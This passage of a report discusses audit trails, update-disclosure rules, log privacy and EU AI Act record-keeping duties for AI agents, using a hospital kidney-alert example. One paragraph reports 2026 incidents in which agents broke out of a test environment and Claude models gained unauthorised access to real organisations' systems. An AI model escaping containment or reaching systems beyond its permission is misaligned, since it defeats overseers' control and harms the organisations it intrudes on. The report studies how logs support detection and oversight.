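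*Release notes* take little effort to write and can cover every change. They help an engineer who already suspects a change and wants its date. They are poor warnings, because a busy reader has to work out which of 40 lines affects her own patients. Microsoft's guidelines advise designers of AI products to limit disruptive changes and to tell users when a system gains or updates a capability. A designer could follow the second guideline and still not mention the change to the kidney threshold, because it gave the agent no new capability.

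*Side-by-side outputs* show people how a change affects cases they recognise. Of these methods, only this one has experimental evidence that it improves decisions. The evidence comes from the study in which people coached a ball-collecting agent, and the benefit depended on showing them the right cases. Compatible retraining helps by leaving fewer changes to announce.

How often should nurses hear from the developer at all? A hospital with 30 AI products, each updated every two weeks, would get 780 notices a year. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore want a rule for choosing. The provider first selects measurements that matter for safe use, for example how many cases the system finds and how often it raises a false alarm. It takes them when the system goes into use, at time t₀, and again after each update, at time tᵢ. If m stands for the whole set of measurements, the provider discloses the update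 when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here Δ measures how far apart the two sets are, most simply as the sum of the differences, and ε is the threshold. The rule applies to updates after which the system still meets its formal requirements. If the system no longer meets them, it needs a new assessment or a return to the old version.

Whether nurses hear about an update depends largely on what the provider measures. The kidney alert update passed its planned tests although it found 88.4% of kidney failures instead of 90%. If false alarms also fell from 20% of alerts to 15%, the differences would add up to 0.016 + 0.05 = 0.066, and a provider with a threshold of 0.10 would tell nobody. Had it also measured the share of failures found in hip patients, which fell from 90% to 30%, the sum would have been 0.666 and the nurses would have got a notice. Ferrario and Hatherley let each provider choose the measurements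 and threshold, but it must document its reasons. They also want the provider to answer for updates it judged too small to disclose, so that a reviewer can question that judgement later.

The rule also misses reversals, because it compares every version with the first one. If the developer now reverses the update, Δ is zero and the rule requires no notice, although nurses who have got used to the new version face as large a change as before. Comparing each update with the version that users last heard about would catch reversals and still prevent many small updates from adding up unnoticed.

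Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the notice with a hypothetical system for stroke patients, which recommends treating them on the spot, transferring them to a specialist centre or monitoring them. After a change to the hospital's scanners, the developer retrains the model. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients. On the screen they already use, the doctors see a line saying "transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". They can tap it for comparisons, while auditors get a fuller record elsewhere.

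They also want the hospital to acknowledge the notice. In their example, four days after the update, a junior doctor who hasn't heard of it sends a patient to the wrong place. The provider can prove that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can prove that this doctor knew about the change. An acknowledgement would provide a record of that, but it might also just shift the blame to a tired doctor who tapped "OK". The hospital should therefore check whether people understood the notice, not just whether they dismissed it.

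### Cost, privacy and surveillance

Storage is cheaper than people tend to expect. Agents usually send the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If a task takes 40 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the full requests total about 1.6 million tokens, or 6.6 megabytes at four bytes per token. Storing only what each step adds, with a note of anything the software trimmed, takes 0.3 megabytes. At 10,000 tasks a day, six months of records would take up 12 terabytes with full requests, or 0.6 terabytes with only the additions and notes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, the monthly bill after six months would be about $240 for the full requests and $12 for the smaller records.

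A hospital can afford to keep every record, but it can't review them all. At three minutes a task, reviewing one day's 10,000 tasks would take 500 hours. The hospital has to choose what to review, such as a random sample, every case where a nurse overruled the agent, and every case near a threshold that has just changed.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because a record detailed enough to explain a mistake is also a detailed medical file. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that attackers can target logs because they contain what users typed and what the agent sent to its tools. Deleting a patient's old entry would also break a hash chain. The usual solution is to keep the personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain, so that the hospital can delete the data when the law requires without breaking the chain.

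A hash alone doesn't hide a kidney score, because there are only 101 possible scores from 0.00 to 1.00 and anyone could hash them all to see which one matches. The software therefore has to add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and delete that number when it deletes the data.

Staff also have reason to worry, because the ward's record shows how long nurses took to approve each proposal, and a manager could use it to rank them by speed or find someone to blame. Nurses who expect this might protect themselves by ordering a test for everybody, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. Yet some researchers want logs to contain more about people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check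 what.

Both sides have a point, and the compromise is to limit who can read each part of the trail. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an outside supervisor see the names of people who objected to a decision but keep them out of the public summary, so that a junior employee can object without being punished. They would also have reviewers judge a decision by what people knew at the time. A ward could similarly give managers the approval rate for the whole ward and open an individual nurse's entries only during an investigation into patient harm. That protects nurses only if the hospital agrees to it before anything goes wrong.

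### Designs that people have tested

Within the limits above, hash chains do what their designers claim, because the claim is mathematical. Companies already use related methods. For example, Alibaba's cloud business keeps tamper-evident records of every credential that its customers' agents create or change, according to Bengio and colleagues. But a sound log may not help anyone find a cause, and there is very little evidence on whether such logs do.

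Ojewale and colleagues wrote a working software library for audit trails and used their imaginary bank and clinic to illustrate how investigators would use it. Yu examined the code of a real open-source agent, about 129,000 lines in 192 files, to find where functions such as logging and security were scattered or missing. Neither study included a test of whether the trail helped operators when a system had changed. Yu's plan for the audit trail lists a strong benefit for trust, but this is a design goal that Yu did not measure. Ferrario and Hatherley's disclosure rule is also a proposal, and they call for tests of how different notices affect people's use of a system. Controlled tests exist mainly for ways of displaying a log, such as VibeTrace, and for showing old and new versions side by side.

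In two incidents in 2026, logs recorded break-ins by AI models but went unread or misunderstood until somebody knew what to look for. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one case per 35,000 transcripts, and reading every transcript at three minutes each would have taken roughly 7,000 hours. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand it until an audit in July.

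### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose purpose could affect people's safety or rights, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major modifications, follow the system's performance after release, and supervise its use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Developers of other high-risk systems, such as a kidney alert, have to work out which events are relevant.

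*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system, according to *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act. Failures in this field can take much longer than six months to detect or investigate. The Boston hospital's amiodarone alert had been malfunctioning for more than three years when an investigator noticed, and the plaintiffs in the Tesla case recovered the crash data after five and a half years.

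None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed some of its duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains all three articles. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The second group probably includes the kidney alert, as a medical device. The new dates apply to both providers and deployers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

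The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which Bengio and colleagues published after an international meeting in May, is more specific but not binding. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. The third principle in its companion report on agents, auditability, is that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a task and afterwards. Under this principle, developers should build the logging and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

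| Record | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Singapore auditability principle |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic log of events | Required | Recommended |
| Exact context, settings and instructions | Left to the provider | Inputs recommended, settings and instructions not named |
| Tool calls and their details | Left to the provider | Recommended |
| Human approval | Named only for remote biometric identification | Not named |
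| Protection against alteration | Not named | Recommended |
| Change record linked to each decision | Not named | Not named |
| Time kept | At least six months | No period given |

Bengio and colleagues see regulators agreeing that logs should be automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act clearly supports automatic logging and doesn't mention tampering, although the Act has separate rules on cybersecurity.

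Ferrario and Hatherley point out that elsewhere the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to cover software versions and planned changes, and requires a new assessment when an unplanned change affects compliance. This documentation is mainly for regulators. A provider could raise the threshold within its planned range and document the change correctly, yet have no duty under the three logging articles to tell the nurses. A hospital that wants notice of changes, a nightly copy of the latest hash or access to the old version will have to ask for them in its contract.
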